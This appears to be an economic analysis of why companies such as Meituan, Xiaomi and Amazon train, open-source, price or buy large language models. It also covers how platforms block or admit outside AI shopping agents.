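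Other open models soon overtook those from Databricks and Snowflake, and neither company released another general model. Databricks signed contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to offer their models to its customers. Snowflake agreed to a $200 million partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and another of the same size with OpenAI two months later. Both companies kept research teams for narrower work, such as search and database queries, so they retained some expertise without the cost of competing with the labs.

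### What separates builders from buyers?

| Company | Choice | Can it buy Claude under Anthropic's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan, Xiaomi, Ant Group | Train their own | No |
| BYD | Uses an open model | No |
| Amazon | Trains its own and buys | Yes |
| SK Telecom | Trains its own | Yes |
| Apple | Buys | Yes, outside China |
| Cursor | Adapts open models and buys | Yes |
| Databricks, Snowflake | Trained their own in 2024, now buy | Yes |

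Access to the best American models explains only part of the pattern. The Chinese carmaker BYD faces the same restrictions as Xiaomi, but in February 2025 it announced that it would build DeepSeek's R1 into its cars' software. SK Telecom, by contrast, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and could buy Claude, but still trained A.X K1 for South Korea's programme of sovereign models.

Companies that keep building their own models seem to expect to use AI across most of their business and not to want to rely on the suppliers available to them. Money doesn't explain why they build while others buy, since Apple could easily outspend Meituan. Apple accepted Google as a supplier, as it already had for web search. Meituan would have to rely on companies that could stop releasing their models openly or, in Alibaba's case, on a direct competitor. Amazon differs from both because it also sells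 models.

When a company began building models also matters. Meituan agreed to buy Light Year in June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama 2, an open model that most businesses could use commercially. Good free models were scarce then, so training one made more sense than it does now. Once Meituan had a team and a cluster of chips, each new model cost less than starting from nothing. Databricks had a team too, but when other models overtook its own, it could sell its customers Claude instead.

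## Do these companies fear losing their customers to AI assistants?

Meituan makes money when people browse restaurants in its app. If they ask an AI assistant for dinner instead, another company may choose the restaurant. Meituan, Alibaba and Amazon all behave as though they take this danger seriously, but their responses rely much more on controlling an app, a shop or a delivery network than on having trained a model.

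### One dinner order

Today, a customer who wants noodles opens the Meituan app and sees a ranked list in which some restaurants have paid for a place near the top. The customer compares a few, picks one and pays in the app. Meituan collects a commission from the restaurant, a delivery fee and some advertising income. It also learns what the customer searched for and passed over, and the customer will probably open the same app tomorrow.

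Now suppose the customer asks an assistant from another company for noodles at about 30 yuan. The assistant picks a restaurant and sends the order to Meituan, whose courier delivers it as before. Meituan still gets the delivery fee and probably the commission, but the customer has seen none of its advertisements. Meituan knows what the customer ordered but not what else the assistant considered. When the customer asks again the next evening, the assistant may send the order to Alibaba or JD.com because they deliver the same noodles for one yuan less.

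### How much Meituan could lose

Meituan's annual report for 2025 breaks down the core business's 260.8 billion yuan of revenue by source. The last column shows how the dinner example applies to each source.

| Source of revenue | Billion yuan | Share | If an outside assistant chooses the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions | 99.2 | 38% | Meituan keeps them, unless the assistant's owner demands a share |
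| Delivery | 96.1 | 37% | Meituan keeps it, because the meal still needs a courier |
| Advertising | 51.5 | 20% | Meituan loses most of it |
| Other | 14.1 | 5% | Little changes |

Advertising is the smallest of the three main sources of revenue but probably the most profitable, because showing an advertisement costs very little, while much of the delivery revenue goes to couriers. In 2024, before the price war, advertising brought in 48.8 billion yuan, almost as much as the core business's total operating profit of 52.4 billion.

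Meituan has since made its advertising revenue harder to track. Its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) combines commissions and advertising under "merchant services", which made up 55% of core revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Without advertising, an average delivery might lose money. Meituan does not disclose how much of its advertising revenue comes from food delivery. If half does, and Meituan delivers 25 billion orders a year, advertising brings in about one yuan per order, which is more than the usual profit per order. Without that income, Meituan would have to charge the restaurant or the assistant's owner more. An order Meituan would not otherwise have received is worth somewhat more than this average suggests, because a courier who carries several meals on one trip costs less per meal.

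Losing a fifth of its advertising would cost Meituan about 10 billion yuan a year, roughly what it spends on AI. The threat is therefore large enough to justify that spending, provided the spending reduces it.

### Platforms that shut agents out

In December 2025, ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant built into a phone made by the Chinese company ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps, for example to compare prices across shops. Within days, some users had trouble logging in to WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, and ByteDance disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. WeChat staff suggested that existing security checks had caused the problem. Users also had trouble using Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, and ByteDance limited what the assistant could do in financial apps.

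Tech Buzz China treats WeChat's limits on messages sent by agents as part of a fight over distribution. ByteDance had its own model and one of the most popular assistants in China, but it still didn't get access to WeChat.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon does have a lot of advertising revenue to protect, about $56 billion in 2024, when the company's total operating profit was about $69 billion.

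On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that it had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The order never took effect, because Perplexity appealed and the courts suspended it, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who gains access to a computer. The court regarded Comet's assistant as "a tool, not a person", so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). On 10 September the court left its decision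 in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

The decision covers only what "access" means in the hacking laws, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers themselves. Part of the court's reasoning was also that Comet sends what it sees through the customer's own device, so an agent that runs entirely on its developer's computers might not get the same protection.

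Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Chesney had already set the trial for 27 September 2027, Miller (2026) reported in May in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*.

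Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before it filed the complaint. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is closer to a commercial motive because it sells advertising there. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

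An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. By that comparison, an outside assistant could come between Amazon or Meituan and their customers, as delivery apps have done with restaurants.

Amazon doesn't object to all agents, since its own, Buy For Me, shops on other companies' websites. Retail Media Breakfast Club's podcast episode *Amazon Wants Your Store Open* argues that this is consistent with blocking Muse, because both policies keep purchases inside Amazon's systems. Amazon Ads also sells advertisements in conversations with the Alexa+ assistant, so Amazon can keep some of its advertising income when customers stop browsing, as long as they talk to Alexa. The security objections to Muse may be sincere, but they don't explain why Amazon wants its own agent to shop on other sites while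 forbidding other companies' agents to shop on Amazon.

OpenAI tried to get shops to cooperate. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy without leaving ChatGPT. The sellers paid OpenAI a fee on each sale. Walmart announced a similar arrangement in October.

In March 2026, OpenAI changed course and let merchants use their own checkouts. A Walmart executive told Wired that customers had been about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. This is one retailer's account of an early version, and Walmart has a stake in the comparison because it prefers to have customers on its own site. Still, OpenAI failed to take over the payment step even though it had one of the best models and the most popular assistant.

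### Platforms that let agents in

Chinese platforms have gone further in connecting assistants to their services. They have a political reason not to block AI agents entirely. In 2025, the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, according to Tech Buzz China.

Alibaba owns both the assistant and the services it needs. On 15 January 2026 it connected its Qwen app to its Taobao marketplace, fast-delivery service, travel site and maps, as well as to Alipay. 南方都市报's *微信AI首批接入名单来了！京东、美团、携程内测多个场景* (2026) reports that users could complete any of more than 400 kinds of task with a single sentence. In February, Alibaba gave away drinks to people who ordered through Qwen, and received over 10 million orders in nine hours. Because the drinks were free, these orders are weak evidence that people will keep ordering this way, but they show that an assistant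 can send a delivery network a great many orders.

A dinner order placed through Qwen can bypass both Meituan's restaurant list and its couriers. Since June, outside companies have also been able to offer their services in Qwen. KFC and the coffee chain Luckin were among the first, and customers can order from them through Qwen and collect the food themselves.

Chinese platforms also have reason to worry that an assistant's owner will enter their business. For example, a company that delivers meals ordered through another company's assistant may later have to compete with that company's own delivery service. *Part II*, from the newsletter aiproem, contrasts China with the United States, where large technology companies have mostly stayed out of one another's main markets. In China, ByteDance began competing with Alibaba in online retail, and Meituan expanded into JD.com's business.

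Meituan chose to work with Tencent, which has a huge number of users but no food delivery service. In June, Wang Xing announced that Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, would be able to call on Meituan's assistant, Xiaomei. A customer makes a request in Yuanbao, which passes it to Xiaomei, and Meituan delivers the order. By 17 June, a journalist had tested the connection between Tencent's agent and Meituan's assistant for 第一财经's *不让阿里通义独美，记者亲测腾讯agent召唤美团助手* (2026). Wang said it was becoming increasingly important for Meituan to serve other companies' AI agents in addition to consumers and merchants.

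This arrangement could protect more of Meituan's business than the dinner example suggests. If Yuanbao forwards only the request for noodles, Xiaomei can still choose and rank the restaurants, and Meituan could sell places in that ranking. If Yuanbao chooses the restaurant and sends a finished order, Meituan only handles the delivery.

A second agreement concerns WeChat, which had 1.43 billion monthly users in March 2026, counting its international version. Many businesses serve customers through mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat. On 8 June, Tencent invited all mini-program developers to open their programs to WeChat's own AI. In the automatic mode, a developer lets Tencent read the program's source code, and the AI works out how to operate the program's pages. Developers can also build the connection themselves, which gives them more control over what the AI may do. Meituan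 developed and tested its connection with the WeChat team, according to 南方都市报.

JD.com and the travel company Ctrip were in the same first group. JD.com also delivers meals, so WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, will have at least two delivery companies to choose from. That weakens Meituan's position when it negotiates with Tencent over commissions or advertising.

In November, Meituan's managers said the WeChat pilot was on schedule. They first want the whole process to work smoothly inside WeChat, and they hope it will later bring in new demand, 东方财富网 reports. New demand matters because Meituan may earn less from an order that moves from its own app to WeChat. 虎嗅 says lasting sales also depend on practical conditions, including equal discounts on both platforms, accurate stock information and working refunds. Companies in the United States haven't settled how to divide the money either, and Bishop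 (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, also asks whether shoppers want agents at all.

### Do people use Meituan's own assistants?

Meituan sells deliveries to other companies' agents, but it is also trying to get customers to use its own agents, Xiaotuan and Xiaomei. Xiaotuan works inside the Meituan app, where it answers questions, compares prices and helps place orders. Meituan describes it as a move from searching to simply making a request. Xiaomei is a separate app.

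There is little published evidence of how much people use Xiaotuan. Its users and requests grew by more than 60% between the May Day and National Day holidays of 2026, according to 虎嗅, but without a starting number we can't tell how many people use it. National Day is also the longer holiday, which would inflate the growth if Meituan counted totals rather than daily averages. In its second-quarter results, Meituan reported a "meaningful increase" in engagement as more people used Xiaotuan, but again gave no figures.

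虎嗅 concluded in late November that Meituan had consumer AI products but no scale, and that the Yuanbao partnership had not yet clearly affected sales. This is one outlet's judgment, but Meituan publishes favorable figures for other products, such as the 3.4 million merchants its AI assistant for businesses helped in 2025, so it would probably publish Xiaomei's user count if it were large.

The two assistants also protect Meituan in different ways. Xiaotuan can make the Meituan app more convenient, but it cannot reach people who have stopped opening the app. Xiaomei could reach them, but it has to compete with WeChat, Doubao and Qwen, which people already use for other things. Even a successful Xiaotuan might reduce advertising income, because an assistant that suggests three restaurants has less room for advertisements than a long list. Meituan might then have to sell placements in its answers,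 as Amazon does with Alexa+, and customers might trust the answers less.

### Does Meituan need its own model to keep its customers?

Wang Xing argues that even a very intelligent assistant cannot know whether a restaurant has a free table. 赵 reports that Wang said more broadly in November that the way people use AI will keep changing, but their basic needs from local services have stayed the same.

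If Wang is right, Meituan has little to fear from a more intelligent assistant, because the assistant would still need information and couriers that Meituan controls. But then Meituan could rent a model for its own assistants and still negotiate from a strong position, so his argument gives it little reason to train LongCat.

Meituan has its greatest advantage with small restaurants that cannot build their own connection to every assistant, while a chain such as KFC can connect directly. Alibaba and JD.com also have couriers and list many of the same restaurants. Meituan still had about 70% of China's food delivery market in June 2025, but Tech Buzz China cites later reports that JD.com was aiming for more than 30% in 2026. Meituan's bargaining power depends on how easily Tencent could send orders to another company, and a better AI model would hardly change that.

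The disputes also suggest that a company can block AI assistants without building a frontier model. Amazon blocked Muse with its terms of service and technical barriers, without using its Nova or Ergo models. WeChat kept Doubao out without needing a better model than ByteDance's.

Meituan relies only partly on LongCat, even for its own assistants. According to its annual report, it developed its AI products with both LongCat and open-source models, and it plans to build a local-services assistant the same way in 2026. It could probably run Xiaotuan on open-source models alone, perhaps with some loss of quality.

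Owning a model would help Meituan more if every good alternative came from a competitor such as Alibaba, so LongCat is again a kind of insurance. It could also help if customers chose assistants mainly by how capable they are. But LongCat is months behind the best models, and Meituan has not shown that LongCat handles dinner orders better than rivals' assistants do.

The fear of losing customers therefore explains Xiaotuan, Xiaomei and the agreements with Tencent much better than it explains LongCat. Meituan probably did not start LongCat out of this fear, since it bought Light Year in 2023, when assistants could not yet reliably order a meal.

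Xiaomi has a stronger case for its own model, because it makes the devices that assistants run on. An assistant built into the operating system can work across all the apps on a phone. Xiaomi's assistant, XiaoAI, already had more than 110 million monthly users in August 2023. The danger for Xiaomi is that its phones could become interchangeable hardware for another company's assistant, as ZTE's phone was for Doubao. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said in June 2026 that without an in-house model the company could not fully control the features that set its devices apart, according to Tech Buzz China. Apple faces the same danger but was willing to rely on Google's Gemini while keeping control of the phone and its operating system.

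## Why do so many of them give the model away?

Meituan published the weights of LongCat-2.5 a week after launching it. Anyone with enough chips, including Meituan's food delivery rival JD.com, can now run the model without paying Meituan. Xiaomi and Ant Group also publish large models. Once a company has trained a model, publishing it costs very little, so even a modest benefit can justify it.

### What they give away

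The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Users may alter the model, sell access to it or build it into a product whose code they keep secret. Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* notes that most of the best Chinese open models use either this licence or Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive. Some other developers are stricter. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and LG ruled out commercial use when it published EXAONE 4.0 in 2025.

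Meituan released LongCat-2.0's weights on 6 July 2026, along with the code to run it and the main technical documents, according to *美团LongCat-2.0宣布开源，王兴称AI是“必答题”* (陆, 2026). It did not release the training data, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot reproduce it or check what it learned from. The model card also grants no rights to Meituan's trademarks or patents. A company that builds on LongCat therefore has less protection against a later patent claim than one that builds on a model under Apache 2.0, which includes a patent licence.

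Lambert points out in Interconnects that a company can publish its general model and still keep the versions it has tuned for its own products. JD.com can download Meituan's LongCat, but not a version Meituan has adapted to its own restaurants and customers. Ant Group gives away somewhat more than Meituan, including snapshots from the middle of training and the software it uses for part of post-training.

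Few people can run the largest models themselves. At one byte per parameter, LongCat-2.0 takes up 1,600 gigabytes, which would fill 25 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. aDeM0Ri's blog post *Un billón de parámetros con licencia MIT* lists 31,722 downloads for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, also under the MIT licence, but argues that people really use the small model. Most users of a trillion-parameter open model probably reach it through a hosting company, which can charge less than the developer's own API.

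### Does a free model help sell something else?

A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, such as petrol with a car. When petrol gets cheaper, people buy more cars. In a 2002 essay on his website, Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that a company should therefore try to make its product's complements as cheap as possible. Ideally, many suppliers would sell them in nearly identical form. He wrote that most companies that spend heavily on open-source software do so as a business strategy, "not because they suddenly stopped believing in capitalism".

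*Laws of Tech*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes several of Spolsky's examples. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell more of the server software that websites run on. Microsoft licensed its operating system to many computer makers instead of only to IBM, so computers became cheap and Microsoft sold more copies. Spolsky thought Sun Microsystems got the strategy backwards. Sun sold computers, but it promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any maker's machine and so made Sun's computers easier to replace.

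The argument fits a cloud company best. Anyone who runs an open model needs chips, and Alibaba and Amazon rent them out. A customer can run Qwen on Amazon's machines or Ergo on Microsoft's, so neither company is guaranteed the business, but each has a good chance of getting some of it.

This explanation is less convincing for Xiaomi. A good assistant makes a phone more useful, so cheap models should help sell phones. But cheap models help every phone maker, and Xiaomi's president has said the company needs its own model to control the features that set its devices apart. If MiMo gives Xiaomi's phones an advantage, publishing it helps competitors catch up. Keeping the versions tuned for its devices private only partly solves this problem.

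An assistant that takes dinner orders complements Meituan's couriers. If good models are free, many companies can offer such assistants, and none of them can charge Meituan much for sending it orders. But Tencent's bargaining power comes from WeChat's users, and a free model won't draw them away. JD.com and Alibaba also benefit from free models. Assistants can also reduce Meituan's advertising income and make Meituan easier to replace, so it could be repeating Sun's mistake.

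Meituan is also a large user of AI, so lower prices could save it money directly. Its employees' agents cost roughly 10 million yuan a day at their peak. If Meituan paid that much to outside suppliers every day, and publishing LongCat lowered the suppliers' prices by 10%, it would save about 365 million yuan a year, or less than 4% of its AI spending. The real saving is probably much smaller, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai already publish good models that keep prices down.

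A saving of this size might justify publishing a finished model, but not training one. Gwern describes making complements cheap as an alternative to producing everything in-house, often a much less expensive one. Meituan, however, pays the full cost of developing its model and then gives it away.

Chips are a better example of a complement for Meituan, which buys tens of thousands of them. 陆 reports that on the day Meituan published the weights of LongCat-2.0, the chip designers Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX announced that the model could run on their chips. If several suppliers compete to run its models well, Meituan can bargain for lower prices. But the companies probably had the model beforehand, since they could hardly have got it running on their chips in a day. Meituan could have got the same help by sharing LongCat privately.

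### The reasons developers give

Companies in China gave Lambert mainly practical reasons for publishing their models. They said it brings them useful feedback and supports other developers. Even after asking directly, Lambert found it hard to tell how much the companies wanted control of their own technology and how much they wanted to help others.

Feedback is less useful for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can send back a repair, but someone who finds a fault in LongCat can usually only report it, and Meituan has to do the retraining. Lambert (2026) concludes in *How open model ecosystems compound* that the developer of an open model bears almost all of its cost. Meituan also can't see how people use LongCat on their own machines, so it learns more from customers of its API.

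Lambert sees a larger benefit in shared research. Lambert cites estimates that experiments take about 80% of the computing behind a leading model and the final training run takes the rest. If the final run of LongCat-2.0 cost 480 million yuan, as estimated earlier, the experiments cost about 1.9 billion. If other developers' findings let Meituan skip a quarter of those experiments, it would save as much as the final run cost.

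But Meituan can get most of those findings from technical reports, and it could read DeepSeek's reports without publishing anything itself. Chinese developers gain from one another's openness, but that doesn't explain why any one of them releases its weights, unless researchers would think badly of a company that used others' work without sharing its own.

Publishing a model could help a company recruit. Researchers can show other employers exactly what they have built, which is useful in a field where people change jobs often. But there is little direct evidence that open weights, as opposed to interesting work and good pay, attract researchers to these companies. Ant Group also gave a senior position on its Ling team to someone with a stake in openness, Richard Bian, who had led the company's open-source office for four years.

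The evidence for reputation as a motive is stronger. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reports that Xiaomi livestreamed part of the post-training of two unreleased models in September 2026. Few viewers could learn much from the broadcast, but it drew attention to the release a few days later. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro then scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of any open-weight model. Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI, scored 44.

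Several closed models were better than Xiaomi's, so the company could claim first place only among open models, and for that it had to publish the weights. It lost first place six weeks later, when Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Meituan has cited outside developers' approval to investors. In August, Wang Xing told analysts that the global developer community had widely validated LongCat-2.0, according to 金融界's *美团王兴：AI模型和产品将用于支持主业发展，不会成为“Token工厂”* (2026). An analyst who cannot judge a model can still understand that programmers chose it. However, 罗超's commentary *详解美团AI* (2026) argues that Meituan does not deliberately chase rankings, because it built LongCat for its own business.

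### Foreign users and the position of a latecomer

A foreign company may not want to send its code or customer data to a server in China. If the weights are open, it can run the model on its own machines without sending the developer anything. In the introduction to its interview with Bian, Interconnects argues that Chinese developers expect few Western companies to pay them, so open models are their only route to wide use in the West.

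Releasing the weights does not remove every concern about Chinese models. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that many companies cannot use Chinese open models even on their own servers. The weights can't send data back to the developer, but without the training data nobody can rule out that a model has learned to insert security holes into the code it writes. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology, including versions from other suppliers. As of 9 November, Franzen had found no similar federal restriction naming Meituan or LongCat-2.5.

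Meituan also has little to gain from foreign users who run LongCat themselves, since they pay it nothing and most will never order a meal from it. Xiaomi sells phones in many countries, so it may benefit more from a good reputation among foreign programmers.

Bian himself attributed Ant's openness to its late start. He doubted that openness was really a choice and noted that the leaders in AI are not the most open companies. He compared the field to a card game in which the leading player has its own strategy and a latecomer does best to follow and avoid mistakes.

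A latecomer that makes its money elsewhere gives up little revenue by giving its model away. If Meituan kept LongCat closed and could sell a trillion tokens a day at $1 per million, it would bring in about 2.4 billion yuan a year before the cost of running the model, or less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. Publishing the weights puts only part of that at risk, because many customers would still find Meituan's API convenient.

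But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models too, and they have no delivery business to support them. Like Meituan, they are Chinese and behind the best American labs. Once several of them give away good models, a Chinese company with a model of similar quality will struggle to charge much for it, whether or not it publishes the weights. This is probably the main reason open weights are so common among Chinese companies outside the AI sector. Publishing the weights also costs little, so it is easy for these companies to do the same.

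Moonshot protects itself a little more than Meituan does. Its licence for Kimi K2.5 requires large commercial users to display the model's name, while Meituan asks for no such credit.

### Trials before the release

A company that plans to publish a model often lets developers try it first. Meituan offered LongCat-2.0 on OpenRouter under the name Owl Alpha, as Open Source For You's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat-2.0 Under MIT License* reports. Xiaomi had done the same in March with MiMo-V2-Pro, which it called Hunter Alpha. Some developers guessed that Hunter Alpha was a new DeepSeek model.

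| Model | What came first | Named launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Anonymous trial, March 2026 | March 2026 | Not at launch |
| LongCat-2.0 | Anonymous trial from late April 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Livestreamed training, September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| LongCat-2.5 | Trial under its own name from 25 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |

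Meituan offered the preview of LongCat-2.5 openly through its own API, according to TechNode's *Meituan releases LongCat-2.5-Preview with image understanding* (2026). By then, LongCat had a reputation among developers, so Meituan had less to gain from hiding its name.

An anonymous trial shows how developers rate a model when they don't know who made it. Many would probably have ignored a programming model from a food delivery company or judged it more harshly. If the trial goes badly, the company can withdraw the model without embarrassment. The company also learns how its servers cope with heavy use and where agents fail on real projects, which are messier than benchmark tasks.

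陆 reports that, according to Meituan, developers found the preview close to Claude Opus 4.6 at using tools and following complex instructions, but behind Opus 4.8. This is Meituan's own summary of their views, so it is not fully independent evidence. The scores on Meituan's model card are broadly consistent with it. LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, against 57.3 for Opus 4.6. The two tied at 73.2 on FORTE, a test of general agent tasks, but LongCat was about four points behind on BrowseComp.

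A free trial gives the developer data from its users. OpenRouter usually warns on its pages for unnamed models that the developer records prompts and answers and may use them to improve the model. For a programming agent, those prompts can include large parts of a company's private code. The Owl Alpha trial may have supplied some of the real agent mistakes that Meituan turned into exercises for LongCat-2.5. Users could run the model privately only after Meituan published the weights, more than two months after the trial began.

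People who don't know who developed a model can't tell who will receive their data or which country's laws apply to it. A programmer at JD.com could have used Owl Alpha to repair delivery software without realising that a competitor might be recording the code. A supplier to the US government could not have checked whether an anonymous model came from a company it had to avoid. Users also can't look up how the developer tested the model for dangerous behaviour or find out what it will cost after the trial.

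A warning that the developer keeps prompts lets careful users stay away or send only harmless material, but to decide whether to trust the developer, they need to know its name.

### Who keeps the best model closed?

Alibaba has published many Qwen models but usually keeps its largest ones closed. It withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed was not a sudden change. Interconnect tells how Alibaba's AI team cancelled its New Year holiday and slept at the office to respond to DeepSeek's success. Alibaba kept the resulting model, Qwen2.5-Max, closed even though DeepSeek had published its own.

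The division makes sense for a cloud company. Free smaller models attract developers, who may then rent Alibaba's machines, while the largest model earns money from customers who need the best Qwen. ByteDance, which also has a cloud division, went further and kept its leading models closed. In May 2026, Lambert described it as the only frontier developer in China that did so.

Amazon's choice is harder to explain. It sells access to its closed Nova models through AWS, where businesses can use them without managing chips. Publishing Ergo could reduce Nova's income, but Amazon can still rent chips to people who run Ergo. Ergo also suits American companies that want an open model and cannot use a Chinese one. Few American developers publish models near the frontier, so Amazon faces less competition there than in closed models, where it trails Anthropic and OpenAI.

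Among these companies, the ones without a large public cloud publish their biggest models, while the ones with a cloud make mixed choices. This is some evidence that having a cloud business affects the decision, but there are only a handful of cases. Tencent, for example, has a cloud division and has published several of its Hunyuan models. A cloud company can earn money from a closed model more easily than Meituan can, but it can also profit when people run an open one.

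### What would make Meituan or Xiaomi stop?

Neither company has to keep releasing its models openly. Lambert found that Chinese developers were "not necessarily absolutists" about openness, and Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro through an API without publishing its weights.

These companies would be most likely to stop giving their models away if they built a much better one. If LongCat or MiMo overtook the best open models by a wide margin, customers could no longer get the same quality free from Moonshot, and selling access would become more profitable. Gwern describes a similar change of mind at Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons. In 2000, the company opened the game's core rules to other publishers, which helped it beat rival games. In 2022, with the game thriving, it tried to impose a stricter licence but backed down after other publishers resisted.

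Meituan might also stop giving LongCat away if the model became more useful to its direct competitors. That could happen if Meituan concentrates its research on local services, as Wang Xing plans. A model that is unusually good at planning deliveries or advising restaurants would help JD.com and Alibaba more than one that is good at programming. Meituan could still publish a general version and keep the specialised one private, but the general version would show less of the company's best work.

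Spending cuts would more likely lead to fewer new models than end publication, because keeping a model closed saves almost no money. New export rules or a serious case of misuse could force either company to stop publishing.

A longer delay between launching a model and publishing it might be the first sign of a change in strategy. Meituan waited about a week with both of its latest flagships, which left it almost no time to earn money as the only seller. If it began to wait several months, it would probably be trying to recover LongCat's costs.

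## What does their entry do to prices, rivals and the AI race?

Companies outside the AI sector offer some of the lowest prices for strong models. Xiaomi's best model costs less than a quarter of what Moonshot charges for input tokens and less than a tenth of what Moonshot charges for output tokens. But these companies did not make Chinese AI cheap on their own. DeepSeek, an AI lab, set the same price as Xiaomi in May 2026.

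### How the prices compare

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The models differ in quality, and some of the prices are older than others.

| Model | Developer | Type | Input | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | Outside company | 0.14 | 0.28 | December 2026 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Outside company | 0.30 | 1.20 | June 2026 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Outside company | 0.435 | 0.87 | September 2026 |
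| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | AI lab, China | 0.435 | 0.87 | May 2026 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | Outside company | 0.80 | 3.20 | December 2024 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | AI lab, China | 2.00 | 10.00 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | AI lab, US | 2.00 | 10.00 | October 2026 |

The figures for Meituan, Moonshot and OpenAI come from three price trackers: LLM Reference (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and Inferse (2026). DeepSeek introduced its V4-Pro price as a temporary 75% discount and made it permanent on 22 May, according to Hassann (2026).

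Meituan's price may not last. Five days after LongCat-2.0 launched, another tracker, modelcompare.dev (2026), listed it at $0.75 and $2.95, about two and a half times as much. That is probably the price without a launch discount. Meituan also sold LongCat-2.5 at a discount in November, so its customers can't yet know what they will pay long term.

Agents make these comparisons harder because they reread the same material, and developers charge much less for input that their servers have recently processed and cached. IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026) puts Xiaomi's discount on cached input at 99%. Moonshot's discount is 90%.

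Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens during a programming job, nine million of them from the cache, and writes 100,000. The job costs about $0.56 with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $4.80 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. With LongCat-2.0 at its launch price, it would cost $0.47, less than with MiMo, even though Meituan charges more for output tokens.

Xiaomi goes further and says its prices are a twentieth to a sixtieth of those of equally intelligent foreign models, IT之家 reports. The gap between list prices in the table is smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 5 times as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro for input and 11 times as much for output. Xiaomi must be comparing MiMo with more expensive models, or counting cached tokens or whole tasks. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses to reach an answer, and some models use many more than others. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $0.13 per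 task in its index for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to Franzen.

### Are the low prices a subsidy?

Open weights can help show whether a developer is selling access to its model at a loss, because other companies can host the same model and sell access too. Those companies have no phone or food delivery business to cover losses. If they charge as little as the developer does, the developer's price probably covers the cost of running the model.

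Xiaomi passes this test. On 4 December, eight providers were selling MiMo-V2.6-Flash, according to *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Cohere and DeepInfra charged the same as Xiaomi, and Featherless charged less than half as much for input. The result is similar for the larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which the hosting company Doubleword sells at almost the same price as Xiaomi, and at half that to customers who can wait up to 24 hours. A start-up may sell at a loss for a while to attract customers, but several hosts are unlikely to all do so with the same model.

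Simple arithmetic also suggests that the price covers running costs. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a million input tokens need about

2 × (42 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 8.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

One Nvidia B300 chip takes about three minutes to do this at the 470 trillion operations per second that the Beam developers achieved per chip. If the chip rents for $5 an hour, that costs 25 cents, while Xiaomi charges 43.5 cents. The cost of output is harder to estimate because the model writes one token at a time, which uses the chip less efficiently.

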